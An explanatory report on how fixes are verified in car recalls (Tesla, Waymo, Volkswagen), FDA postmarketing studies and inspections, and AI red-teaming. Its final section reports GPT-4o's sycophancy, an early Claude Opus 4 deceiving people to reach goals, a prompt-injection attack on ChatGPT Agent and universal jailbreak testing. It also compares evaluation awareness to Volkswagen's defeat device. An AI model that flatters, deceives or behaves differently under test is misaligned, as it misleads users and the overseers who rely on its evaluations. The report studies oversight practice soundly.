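| End of quarter | Cars reported as repaired | Share of the 2,031,220 recalled |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% |
| June 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% |
| December 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% |
| December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% |

Tesla reported no cars as unreachable, scrapped, stolen or exported in any of the eight quarters. That is very unlikely to be correct for two million cars, some from 2012. Some of the 23,728 cars without the update are probably wrecks, which would make the true coverage slightly higher than 98.8 percent.

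NHTSA opened a recall query on 25 April 2024, less than five months after the recall. Its opening document, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), lists 20 crashes after the remedy, with no injuries or deaths recorded. Twenty crashes among so many cars is weak evidence that the remedy failed. NHTSA would need to know the number of miles driven on Autopilot and the number of similar crashes, both before and after the remedy, to tell whether it had reduced crashes.

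NHTSA had two better reasons for doubt. Its preliminary tests of updated cars had raised concerns, although the opening document contains no test results. Tesla had also said that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. A car could therefore count as repaired in Tesla's reports with that part switched off. To measure coverage properly, Tesla would have had to report both how many cars had installed the software and how many had the new protection switched on.

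Tesla had also sent out other updates that seemed to address the same concerns but were not part of the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why. Apart from the legal question, extra updates make a remedy hard to evaluate. If crashes fall after three changes in six months, nobody can easily tell which change was responsible and must be kept in later versions.

NHTSA's query was still open in autumn 2025, about a year and a half after it began. In January 2026 Tesla filed its eighth quarterly report, the last one required. By then the company had nearly finished counting installations, but NHTSA could not determine from that count whether the fix was adequate.

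In a simpler case, Tesla recalled about 376,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2023 model year in February 2025 because an overstressed circuit board could cut off the power steering. An earlier software update contained the fix, and nearly all the cars already had it. NHTSA had been investigating since 2023 and closed the case after the recall.

Manufacturers can more easily verify a fix for a fault like a failing steering board than one for driver inattention. When a steering board fails, the driver sees a warning and the car usually goes to a workshop, so the manufacturer can compare the number of failures before and after the update. Driver inattention, the problem in the Autopilot case, leaves no such record until there is a crash, and even then investigators may disagree about how much it contributed. Many AI deficiencies are closer to the Autopilot case because they depend on what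 users do and often leave no trace that the developer would notice.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Drivers there must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its *stop arm*, a stop sign on the side of the bus. In autumn 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

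Waymo found a cause that month and described it in its defect report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. That design caused no trouble around school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on. Neither feature was obviously dangerous on its own, and testing the new prediction method alone might not have revealed the problem.

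Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a correction without waiting for its next regular release. Between 5 and 17 November it updated all 3,067 affected cars. It owned all of them, so it didn't have to notify other owners or persuade them to accept the repair. It filed the recall on 10 December, after the updates were complete. Waymo listed 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

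The Austin Independent School District in Texas counted 19 times since the start of the school year that a Waymo car had passed a stopped bus, according to a district letter described by The Robot Report. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the incidents came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Some of those five may have happened during the 12 days Waymo took to install the update.

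The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school, an interim measure that would have been fairly easy to check. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at those times, whether it had developed a software fix and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo agreed to the recall but refused to suspend its service because it believed the updates were sufficient.

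#### The wrong answer from Michigan

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the last car received the update, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was picking up students. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot order recalls.

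The Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a human remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo car, and there were no crashes.

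Waymo's recall described a fault in which a car stops for a bus and its software then wrongly determines that the car is in the way. In January, the car stopped and requested help, and a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. The November update may have completely corrected the original fault, but it would not have prevented this incident. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so the assistant's answer may not be the full explanation. The car's software might have contributed by requesting help with a bus it should have recognised, or by giving too much weight to the reply.

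This is a serious problem with defining a deficiency by its cause. Such a definition helps engineers find a repair, but children getting off a bus are equally at risk whichever part of the system makes the mistake. If the parties had defined the deficiency as "the car passes a stopped school bus", Waymo would have had to test the whole service, including its remote staff. The equivalent for an AI chat product would be testing the complete product after retraining its model.

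The incidents continued into the spring. The NTSB added one from 14 January to its investigation, and another from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, concluded that the recall had not fully fixed the problem. He wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the NTSB's final report is likely to take 12 to 24 months.

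#### The recall query of November 2026

NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation on 6 November 2026 and opened a recall query, RQ26006, in its place. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires* (2026). NHTSA wants to know whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

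The incident rate could have fallen even if most incidents came after the fix, because the period after it was longer. Waymo released the faulty software widely in mid-September and completed the update about nine weeks later, while the period afterwards covers much more of the school year. If there were 12 incidents in those nine weeks and 14 in the next 18, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about 40 percent. The fleet was also growing, so the rate per mile would have fallen further.

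Even on this favourable reading, the fix would be incomplete. If NHTSA's total includes the 12 citations that Waymo listed from before 17 November, at least 13 incidents must have happened afterwards. Outsiders cannot check this calculation because NHTSA's opening document marks the total as confidential, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Other published counts do not match. Austin's schools recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's six, but the table in NHTSA's document lists only eight citations from Austin.

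Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. If this is right, the later improvements may have succeeded where the November update did not. But the lack of citations is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Violations can also go uncited, since someone has to record each one and someone else has to act on it.

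A better measure would be the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the car drove past. Waymo could calculate this from its cars' recordings, by month and software version. School districts could check some of the figures against footage from buses with cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm. With both sources, NHTSA could tell whether the remaining incidents came from the software, the remote staff or something else. It could also compare Waymo with human drivers, who passed the same bus five times on 12 January.

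### Flooded roads and temporary limits

Waymo acted differently on 20 April 2026, when one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software could slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it. The same day, Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and changed its maps. It began a recall four days later, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. The recall, which became news in May, covered 3,791 vehicles (The Next Web, 2026).

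These changes reached every affected car within a day, but they were an interim measure. The cars still had software that could drive them into water, though Waymo had reduced how often they would encounter it. The protection depended on weather information and maps, so it could fail if a road that the company had not marked flooded suddenly.

In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA called the new limits an "interim remedy" and described the final remedy as still under development. It also required Waymo to file an amended defect report describing the final remedy. Without that requirement, Waymo could have reported 100 percent coverage on the first day and had little reason to keep working on a final remedy.

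An interim measure of this kind leaves passengers without a ride in some weather. This gives the company a reason to finish the permanent repair, but also a reason to loosen the limits early, as British police chiefs did when their higher face recognition threshold produced too few leads. The plan should therefore state what evidence would allow the company to lift the limits. In this case, it might be a set number of test drives towards standing water, at several speeds and depths, in which the car stops every time.

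Waymo used a similar approach for another fault, which could lead its cars to enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. It restricted freeway driving while it developed software to detect and avoid such zones, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of that recall. At the end of November 2026, Waymo issued another recall involving closed freeway lanes, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes a second recall that day, for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

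A temporary limit on service would have suited the school-bus problem at least as well as it suited the flooding, because bus timetables are far easier to predict than floods and the district had proposed the hours. Waymo decided against a limit on the assumption that the November update was sufficient, and the January incident showed that it was not. In its defense, Waymo might say that suspending a taxi service twice every school day would have inconvenienced many people over a fault that had caused no collision, and that human drivers pass school buses too.

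### Volkswagen: a repair that failed its re-test

A decade earlier, regulators had shown how much re-testing repaired cars can reveal beyond a count of repairs. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of diesel cars on the road, and they published their report in May 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, pollutants that harm the lungs, although the model had passed the official laboratory test. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014, it began a voluntary recall of about 500,000 cars in the United States to update their software.

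The California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator, then tested repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road, in coordination with the federal Environmental Protection Agency. It found that the recall had reduced emissions only slightly, and widened its tests to find out why. None of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results. The two agencies said they would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained a *defeat device*, software that detected official tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them.

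Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on laboratory rollers. The cars would have kept passing the standard test if regulators had repeated it. Regulators found the fault by testing under conditions the software did not recognise. Evaluation awareness in an AI model can mislead testers in a similar way, although Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately and a model may develop the ability without anyone intending it.

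The regulators also had leverage that NHTSA lacks in a recall query. Volkswagen needed their approval to sell its next models, so delay was expensive for the company, but Tesla and Waymo could keep operating while NHTSA investigated.

A court approved a settlement for Volkswagen's two-litre cars in October 2016. The company had to buy back or modify at least 85 percent of them by the end of June 2019. For each percentage point it fell short nationally, it would pay another $85 million into a fund for reducing pollution. Owners who took part also received thousands of dollars in compensation, which helps explain why the parties could set a target so far above an ordinary recall's completion rate.

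The Volkswagen settlement had a separate requirement for effectiveness. Volkswagen had to submit test data and get approval from federal and Californian regulators before it could offer a modification. The approved modifications cut emissions substantially but did not bring every car down to the original limit. Regulators accepted this partly because many of the cars would otherwise have been scrapped, and they required Volkswagen to pay $2.7 billion into a fund to offset the excess pollution.

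## Drug approvals: studies promised after approval and how many were delivered

Volkswagen had to give regulators its test data before it could offer owners a modification, but drug companies can often start selling a product and send the FDA part of the evidence years later. The FDA keeps a public register of the studies companies have promised and their due dates, so outsiders can count how many were delivered.

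### Requirements, commitments and their dates

A *postmarketing requirement* is a study that a law or regulation requires a company to do after approval. A *postmarketing commitment* is a study that the company has agreed to in writing but is not legally required to do. The FDA can impose a requirement to examine a serious safety risk, to test in children a drug approved for adults, or to confirm the benefit of a drug approved on early evidence. A few requirements cover drugs that the FDA approved on animal data because human trials would have been unethical or impossible, such as drugs for chemical attacks and other emergencies.

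Each study has a schedule, normally recorded in the approval letter, with dates for sending the FDA the final protocol (the detailed plan of the study), completing the study, and submitting the final report. The protocol date matters because it commits the company to a way of measuring success before there are any results. The company reports on progress every year, and each study has one of seven status labels.

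| Status | Meaning | How the FDA counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The study has not started, and its planned start date has not passed. | Open, on schedule |
| Ongoing | The study is under way and keeping to its original schedule. | Open, on schedule |
| Delayed | The study is behind its original schedule. | Open, off schedule |
| Terminated | The company ended the study early and has not sent a final report. | Open, off schedule |
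| Submitted | The company has sent the final report. | Open, on schedule |
| Fulfilled | The FDA has told the company in writing that it has met the obligation. | Closed |
| Released | The FDA has told the company in writing that it need not do the study, because the study is no longer feasible or useful or the drug's application has been withdrawn. | Closed |

A company can get a study to "submitted" on its own, but only the FDA can mark it "fulfilled". An AI developer that announces a fix and sends its test results to an evaluator has reached the equivalent of "submitted".

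### One study, from pending to submitted

Arikayce is an inhaled antibiotic for lung infections caused by *Mycobacterium avium* complex, a group of bacteria. The FDA approved it on 28 September 2018 for patients who still had the infection after at least six months of other drugs. The evidence was that the bacteria disappeared from patients' sputum, which does not prove that patients felt better or lived longer. The FDA therefore required a randomised, placebo-controlled trial of the drug's benefit to patients. The list of infectious disease approvals in the FDA's *Ongoing* gives 30 June 2024 as the original due date for the final report.

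Under the FDA's definitions, the study began as *pending*. The manufacturer, Insmed, started its trial program in the last quarter of 2020, two years after approval. The study then became *ongoing*, if it was still on schedule. By 1 July 2024 at the latest, it was *delayed*, because the final report was overdue. In January 2025, six months after the final report was due, Insmed (2025) announced that it had finished enrolling patients.

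In March 2026, Insmed (2026) announced that it had completed the study intended to meet the requirement, and reported the results. It then applied for wider use of the drug and for full approval of the existing use. The FDA's decision is due by 28 January 2027, according to Insmed (2026). If the application included the final report, the study is now *submitted*, and it will become *fulfilled* only when the FDA confirms in writing that the requirement has been met.

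Two status labels could mislead someone looking up this study. "Submitted" counts as on schedule, so a study whose report arrives about two years late moves back into the on-schedule total. The FDA also lists an accelerated approval as "ongoing" until the drug receives full approval, even if its trial is badly delayed.

Patients taking Arikayce had a significantly greater improvement in respiratory symptoms after 13 months than the comparison group (van Ingen, 2026, *ENCORE ALIS Data Could Reshape First-Line MACLD*). But the company settled on this as the trial's main measure while the trial was running. According to Citeline's *Insmed Makes A Case For Accelerated Approval Of First-Line Arikayce Use*, a separate trial had first checked that the symptom questionnaire was reliable. Changing the main measure is legitimate if nobody has seen the results, and van Ingen attributes the choice of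 a patient-reported score partly to an FDA requirement. Outsiders still need a dated record of such a change, since a company that had seen its results could pick whichever measure looked best.

The trial also enrolled newly diagnosed patients who had not yet taken antibiotics, but the 2018 approval covers patients whose earlier treatment had failed. The FDA now has to decide whether a benefit in newly diagnosed patients confirms a benefit in those the approval covers.

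### The official figures for 2024

The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal year 2024 came out in April 2026, almost 19 months after that year ended. It shows that 402 companies had open obligations. Of 1,636 open requirements, 1,147 (70 percent) were on schedule, as were 307 of 386 open commitments (80 percent).

The 70 percent figure overstates progress because 616 of the 1,147 requirements counted as on schedule were pending, meaning they were not yet due to start. Without the pending requirements, 531 of 1,020 were on schedule, or 52 percent.

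Companies had submitted final reports for 185 of the open requirements, or 11 percent. Eglovitch (2026) misread the headline figure in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*, reporting that 70 percent of open requirements "were submitted on time".

The results also vary widely with the reason for the requirement.

| Reason for the requirement | Open | Off schedule | Off schedule, as a share of all open | Off schedule, leaving out pending studies |
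|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies in children | 620 | 252 | 41% | 66% |
| Safety risks | 885 | 218 | 25% | 40% |
| Accelerated approval | 113 | 19 | 17% | 23% |
| Approval on animal data | 18 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| All requirements | 1,636 | 489 | 30% | 48% |

The last column probably makes companies look worse than they are. A study that finishes on time leaves the table once the FDA accepts its report, while a late study stays in it year after year.

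Whether a study counts as delayed also depends on which due date is used. For most studies, the FDA compares progress with the original schedule, even if it has since agreed that the company needs more time. Studies in children are an exception, because the FDA can formally extend their deadlines and then treats the new date as the original one. Suppose a company owes a report in June 2024 and gets an extension to June 2026. In December 2024, the FDA would classify a study in children as on schedule but a safety study with the same history as delayed. Studies in children have the worst record in the table despite this more lenient rule. A register that showed both the original and extended dates would let readers see how late a study is and whether the regulator accepted the delay.

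The accuracy of the labels also depends on the information behind them. In fiscal year 2024, companies failed to send 101 of the 750 annual status reports that were due, and in those cases the FDA relies on the latest information it has. An earlier review by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton found serious errors in the labels for obligations that had been open in 2007. The FDA had listed 63 percent as pending, but the documents showed that only 14 percent were. Correcting the labels raised the share with a submitted report from 14 to 36 percent and the delayed share from 7 to 15 percent, so the FDA had understated both finished and late work. It has since changed its tracking procedures.

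### Following the same studies for years

Comparing yearly totals doesn't show whether companies are improving. In fiscal year 2019, 79 percent of open requirements were on schedule, but the FDA warns against reading a trend into such figures because the studies counted keep changing. Following a fixed group of studies from the start is more informative.

According to FDA figures, companies had fulfilled 35 percent of the post-approval study requirements set in fiscal year 2018 by September 2024. The FDA had released companies from 20 percent, and 24 percent were delayed. Fulfilled requirements were the largest group but not a majority, although the FDA introduces these figures by stating that most requirements from the earlier years were fulfilled.

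Companies fulfilled 69 percent of commitments from the same year, a much higher share than for requirements. Requirements include many slow studies, such as trials in children, and the two groups may differ in other ways, so the gap does not show that legal force makes companies less diligent.

A much longer record covers 1,553 obligations that were open at the FDA's drug centre in September 2007. The FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* reports that 98 percent were closed by the end of 2024. Companies fulfilled 1,119 of the closed obligations, and the FDA released them from the other 406. Release can be sensible, for instance when a company stops selling the drug, but it means the FDA closed about a quarter of these obligations without the study it had originally wanted.

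In independent research published in 2017, Woloshin and colleagues traced studies that the FDA had called for in 2009 and 2010 (*New England Journal of Medicine*), while Naci, Smalley and Kesselheim looked only at drugs with accelerated approval (*JAMA*). The inspector general of the US health department, which oversees the FDA, examined three decades of accelerated approvals in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*.

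| Source | Sample | Follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 316 requirements set in fiscal year 2018 | 6 to 7 years | 35% fulfilled |
| FDA | 1,553 obligations open in 2007 | 17 years | 72% fulfilled, 26% released |
| Woloshin and colleagues | 614 studies set in 2009 and 2010 | 5 to 6 years | 54% completed, 20% not started |
| Naci and colleagues | 38 studies for drugs with accelerated approval, 2009 to 2013 | At least 3 years | 50% completed |
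| HHS OIG | 278 accelerated approvals, 1992 to 2021 | Less than 1 year to 30 years | 37% had an incomplete trial |

The results are closer than they look because Woloshin and colleagues counted completed studies, whereas "fulfilled" also requires the FDA's agreement. If the FDA's 2018 group includes commitments and reports awaiting review, the share is 206 of 416, or 50 percent. About half of promised studies seem to be finished after five to seven years, and most of the rest take much longer or never happen. The vehicle completion rates in the previous section are somewhat higher, but a recall repair usually takes a few hours and a clinical trial takes years.

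In the inspector general's sample, 35 of the 104 approvals with incomplete trials had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four of the 35 had trials that were five to nearly twelve years late. The public health insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials. A later study of accelerated approvals, described by HCPLive, found that companies had missed the agreed date for most confirmatory studies, although its follow-up was short for the newest drugs.

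### Makena: twelve years from approval to withdrawal

*Accelerated approval* lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious condition based on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Tumour shrinkage, for example, can stand in for longer survival. The company must then run a *confirmatory trial* to show the benefit is real. The FDA's drug centre approved 307 drugs this way between 1992 and 2023, according to HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025).

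Makena, a hormone injection, was meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one premature baby. In the trial of 463 women behind the application, 36 percent of those who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those who received a placebo. Fewer early births served as a surrogate for healthier babies. The FDA's reviewers at first refused to approve the drug on the basis of this one trial. They agreed in 2011, after three rounds of review, on condition that a confirmatory trial settle most of their doubts.

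That trial enrolled about 1,700 women and failed in 2019. Serious complications or death affected 5.6 percent of newborns in the Makena group and 5.0 percent in the placebo group. The drug did not reduce early births either, so the second trial did not reproduce the surrogate result that the approval was based on.

An FDA advisory committee voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The manufacturer refused to withdraw the drug, arguing that women had no other treatment and that further study was needed. It also pointed out that most women in the second trial lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of premature birth. The objection was reasonable because a drug can help high-risk patients and do little for others. But FDA staff searched the second trial for a group that had clearly benefited and found none.

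The FDA announced in October 2020 that it intended to withdraw Makena's approval. The manufacturer requested a hearing, and two years later a second committee heard the case and voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. Patients paid for Makena throughout the dispute, until it left the market in April 2023.

A requirement, a deadline and a completed trial were therefore not enough. The parties had not agreed in advance what would happen if the trial failed, so the manufacturer could keep selling the drug while it argued. The equivalent in AI would be a plan that includes a re-test but doesn't specify whether the developer must restrict a model that fails it.

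#### The 2022 reform

A law Congress passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must now report on these trials about every six months instead of once a year. The law also created a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs and a council of senior FDA officials to keep decisions consistent.

The first of these powers would not have helped with Makena, because its confirmatory trial was already enrolling women when the FDA approved the drug. The faster withdrawal procedure might have saved most of the 30 months between the FDA's announcement and the withdrawal. The FDA first used it on Pepaxto, a cancer drug, and took about seven months, from July 2023 to February 2024, but the company had less reason to prolong the dispute because it had stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in 2021.

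In a 2025 review of 24 accelerated approvals, the inspector general found concerns about three: Makena, the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, and eteplirsen, a treatment for a fatal muscle disease. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when the new council must advise on an application. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026, according to the HHS OIG page for *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*.

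Late evidence can also let an unverified claim become a precedent for approving other products, as happened with eteplirsen. The FDA approved it in 2016 although its own review team thought the effect on the surrogate, a muscle protein, was too small. The confirmatory trial was due to finish in 2021 but had still not confirmed a benefit eight years after approval. Meanwhile, the FDA approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate. HHS OIG found in the files that a reviewer of one of them doubted the evidence but felt bound by the earlier decisions.

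### Why studies are late

Companies often blame delays on slow enrolment, which is plausible because once a drug is on sale, patients can get it from their own doctors and have little reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. With Makena, for example, American doctors were already prescribing the hormone widely, so the company recruited most of the women for its trial abroad. The FDA accepts that enrolment can be harder for a marketed drug. According to BioPharma Dive, the inspector general's 2022 work also identified changes in standard treatment and in drug ownership as common causes of delay.

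But slow enrolment cannot explain everything. Insmed started the Arikayce trial program two years after approval, so much of the time allowed had passed before the first patient could enrol. A shortage of patients also doesn't explain 101 missing status reports, since companies can write those without enrolling anyone. Confirmatory trials for accelerated approvals are off schedule less often than safety studies or studies in children. They should have an especially bad record if availability on the market were the main obstacle, though they may also get more attention from companies and the FDA.

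The FDA's published figures don't show how many delays were justified. The law excuses a company that shows good cause for missing a safety study's deadline, but the FDA labels the study "delayed" either way. The research HCPLive described could not identify the reasons for delays either. The register would be more useful if it included a short reason for each late study and whether the FDA accepted it.

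### Penalties

If a company misses a deadline for a required safety study without good cause, the FDA can treat its drug as *misbranded*, which makes selling it illegal. The FDA can also seek fines. Before adjustments for inflation, the statute allows up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding. If the violation continues after a written notice, the fine starts at $250,000 for the first 30 days and doubles every 30 days until it reaches $1 million per period. The total is capped at $10 million, which a company would reach after almost a year of continued violation.

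Even the maximum fine is small compared with the sales of a successful drug. Arikayce earned about $364 million worldwide in 2024, or roughly $1 million a day, so a $10 million fine would equal about ten days' revenue from a drug of that size. Banning sales would hurt a company much more, but the threat is hard to carry out because a ban would also take the medicine away from patients.

The FDA's annual report lists its enforcement powers but not how often it has used them, so the best available evidence is indirect. The researchers cited by HCPLive concluded that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays", and the number of overdue studies is consistent with that. Companies do sometimes lose accelerated approvals. The inspector general found that 13 percent had been withdrawn by 2022, with half of those withdrawals occurring since January 2021, but this includes drugs that companies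 withdrew voluntarily.

Commercial incentives may work better than fines. Citeline estimated that the market for Arikayce as a first treatment was up to five times its existing market. Insmed needed the overdue trial to reach those patients, so it had a strong reason to finish it. A company that already has all the approved uses it wants for a drug has no such reason, and it could lose the product if the trial fails.

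### Promised evidence and promised repairs

Most of these obligations are promises to produce evidence, so a company can meet one with a study showing that its product does not work. For an AI model, the closest equivalent is a developer's promise to investigate a suspected weakness. Setting dates for a protocol, completion and a report would work equally well there.

The FDA's inspections of drug factories are a closer parallel, because an outsider finds the fault. If inspectors discover that a laboratory repeats failed purity tests until a batch passes, then deletes the failed results, they include this in a written list of observations, known as a Form 483, which they give the managers at the end of the visit. If the company replies within 15 working days, the FDA will normally consider the reply before deciding on further action.

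A good reply covers more than the batch the inspectors examined. The company needs to find out how many other results its staff deleted, whether unsafe medicine reached patients, and why the laboratory's controls allowed the deletions. The reply then sets out corrections with dates and supporting documents. If the company only retrained its staff, the computer system would remain open to the same abuse, much as an AI model trained only on the reported attacks can remain vulnerable to similar ones.

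If the violations are serious or the reply is inadequate, the FDA may send a *warning letter* and publish it. The company must again respond within 15 working days, describing what it has corrected and explaining any corrections that will take longer. Meanwhile, the FDA can refuse to approve new drugs from the factory, or block imports if the factory is abroad, so delay may cost the company far more than a fine.

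The process ends with a *close-out letter*, which the FDA issues only after it has verified the corrections, usually by inspecting the factory again. The company's assurance that it has acted, or will act, is not enough. This is much stricter than a recall report, in which the manufacturer counts its own repairs. It is also stricter than most announcements of AI fixes, because the FDA has a legal right to enter the factory and examine the original records.

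A close-out letter covers only the violations in the warning letter and does not certify the whole factory. If the company relapses, the FDA can inspect again and take new action. The FDA does not issue close-out letters for violations that by their nature cannot be corrected. A dangerous capability in an open-weight AI model may likewise be impossible to correct once people have downloaded the model.

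## AI red-teaming: what developers and testers have reported about fixes

AI has no equivalent of the FDA's close-out letter. When a tester finds a fault in a model, the public usually learns about the repair from the developer's blog post or system card, sometimes with a matching post from the tester. Developers and testers choose what to include, so outsiders can check some cases much more fully than others. A reader would want to know what the tester found and in which version, how soon the developer acted, who tested the repair, and what each side published.

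### Two repairs without a reported outside re-test

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users, two days after fully releasing it. This was a *rollback*, or return to an earlier version. A rollback is quick, and its result is fairly predictable because people have already used the older version. OpenAI also published an unusually frank account of what went wrong before the release. Automated tests and a trial with some users had gone well, but some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and the company released it anyway.

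OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy at the time, so it had no scores to compare the withdrawn version with the restored one. That August, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5 system card that sycophantic answers in ChatGPT were 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o. The figures are encouraging, but OpenAI measured them itself, and the GPT-4o in the comparison was not the version it had withdrawn.

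Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, included an assessment by Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo found that an early version of the model deceived people at high rates when deception helped it reach a goal. It advised Anthropic not to release that version, even inside the company.

Anthropic attributed the behaviour largely to a training fault and wrote that it had dealt with this in the released version. The system card gives Apollo's results only for the early version. Anthropic tested the released one itself, so readers could not tell whether Apollo would have changed its advice. IBM's 2018 repair of its face classifier illustrates the risk, since it looked much better in the company's own test than in the outside re-test. Anthropic's claim may well have been right, and many of Apollo's scenarios were extreme.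 But when a developer publishes an outsider's objection, the most persuasive evidence it can offer of a fix is a re-test by that outsider.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested other Claude models, including Opus 4.1, for similar problems and published its findings in November 2025. Those tests came too late to settle whether the May repair had worked.

Lack of time is a common reason for skipping a re-test, but not always a good one. Irregular, a security company that tests unreleased models for the leading developers, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the usual turnaround for its evaluations is 48 to 72 hours. Apollo's work may take longer. Still, if a full round of tests takes three days, repeating the part that failed should rarely delay a launch by more than that.

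### Government testers and repeated rounds

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that can browse websites and operate a computer on a user's behalf. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre within NIST, examined it in July 2025, first through early access and then in its released version. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used these to take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time.

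OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. Its account does not mention a re-test, although a basic one would have taken little effort. If CAISI had repeated the attack ten times and failed each time, it could have been fairly sure that the attack no longer worked. An attack that still worked half the time would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing ten times in a row.

Ten failures would not have shown that the agent could resist similar attacks. CAISI's attack combined ordinary software flaws with a weakness in the AI, and removing any one of these was enough to stop it. The weakness in the AI was probably harder to remove than the software flaws. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published the same month, reports how well the model ignored hostile instructions on web pages. In the hardest test, the model protected the user's data in 67 percent of cases,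 compared with 75 percent for an earlier OpenAI product. The tests left out the product's other protections, so users were safer than these figures suggest, but the results still indicate a problem that OpenAI was unlikely to have solved in a day.

AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards was slower and produced better evidence. From May to August 2025, AISI tested prototypes of the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, looking for *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get around a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

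OpenAI fixed some faults by changing the product's software, others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and others by retraining the filters that look for dangerous content. AISI also tested the complete product and found settings that let harmful material through unchecked, which tests of the model alone would have missed.

This was adaptive testing, and AISI also had advantages that real attackers lack. It could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, use versions of the model without some protections, and test without the system that bans suspicious accounts. A safeguard that withstands these conditions should be harder for ordinary attackers to defeat.

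AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, universal attacks needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while AISI was developing them, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. The tests couldn't confirm this because the banning system was switched off, and an attacker could spread the work over many accounts. OpenAI's account gives no success rate for any round, so readers can't tell how much stronger the safeguards became. AISI has kept looking for new attacks, and in February 2026 it published an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

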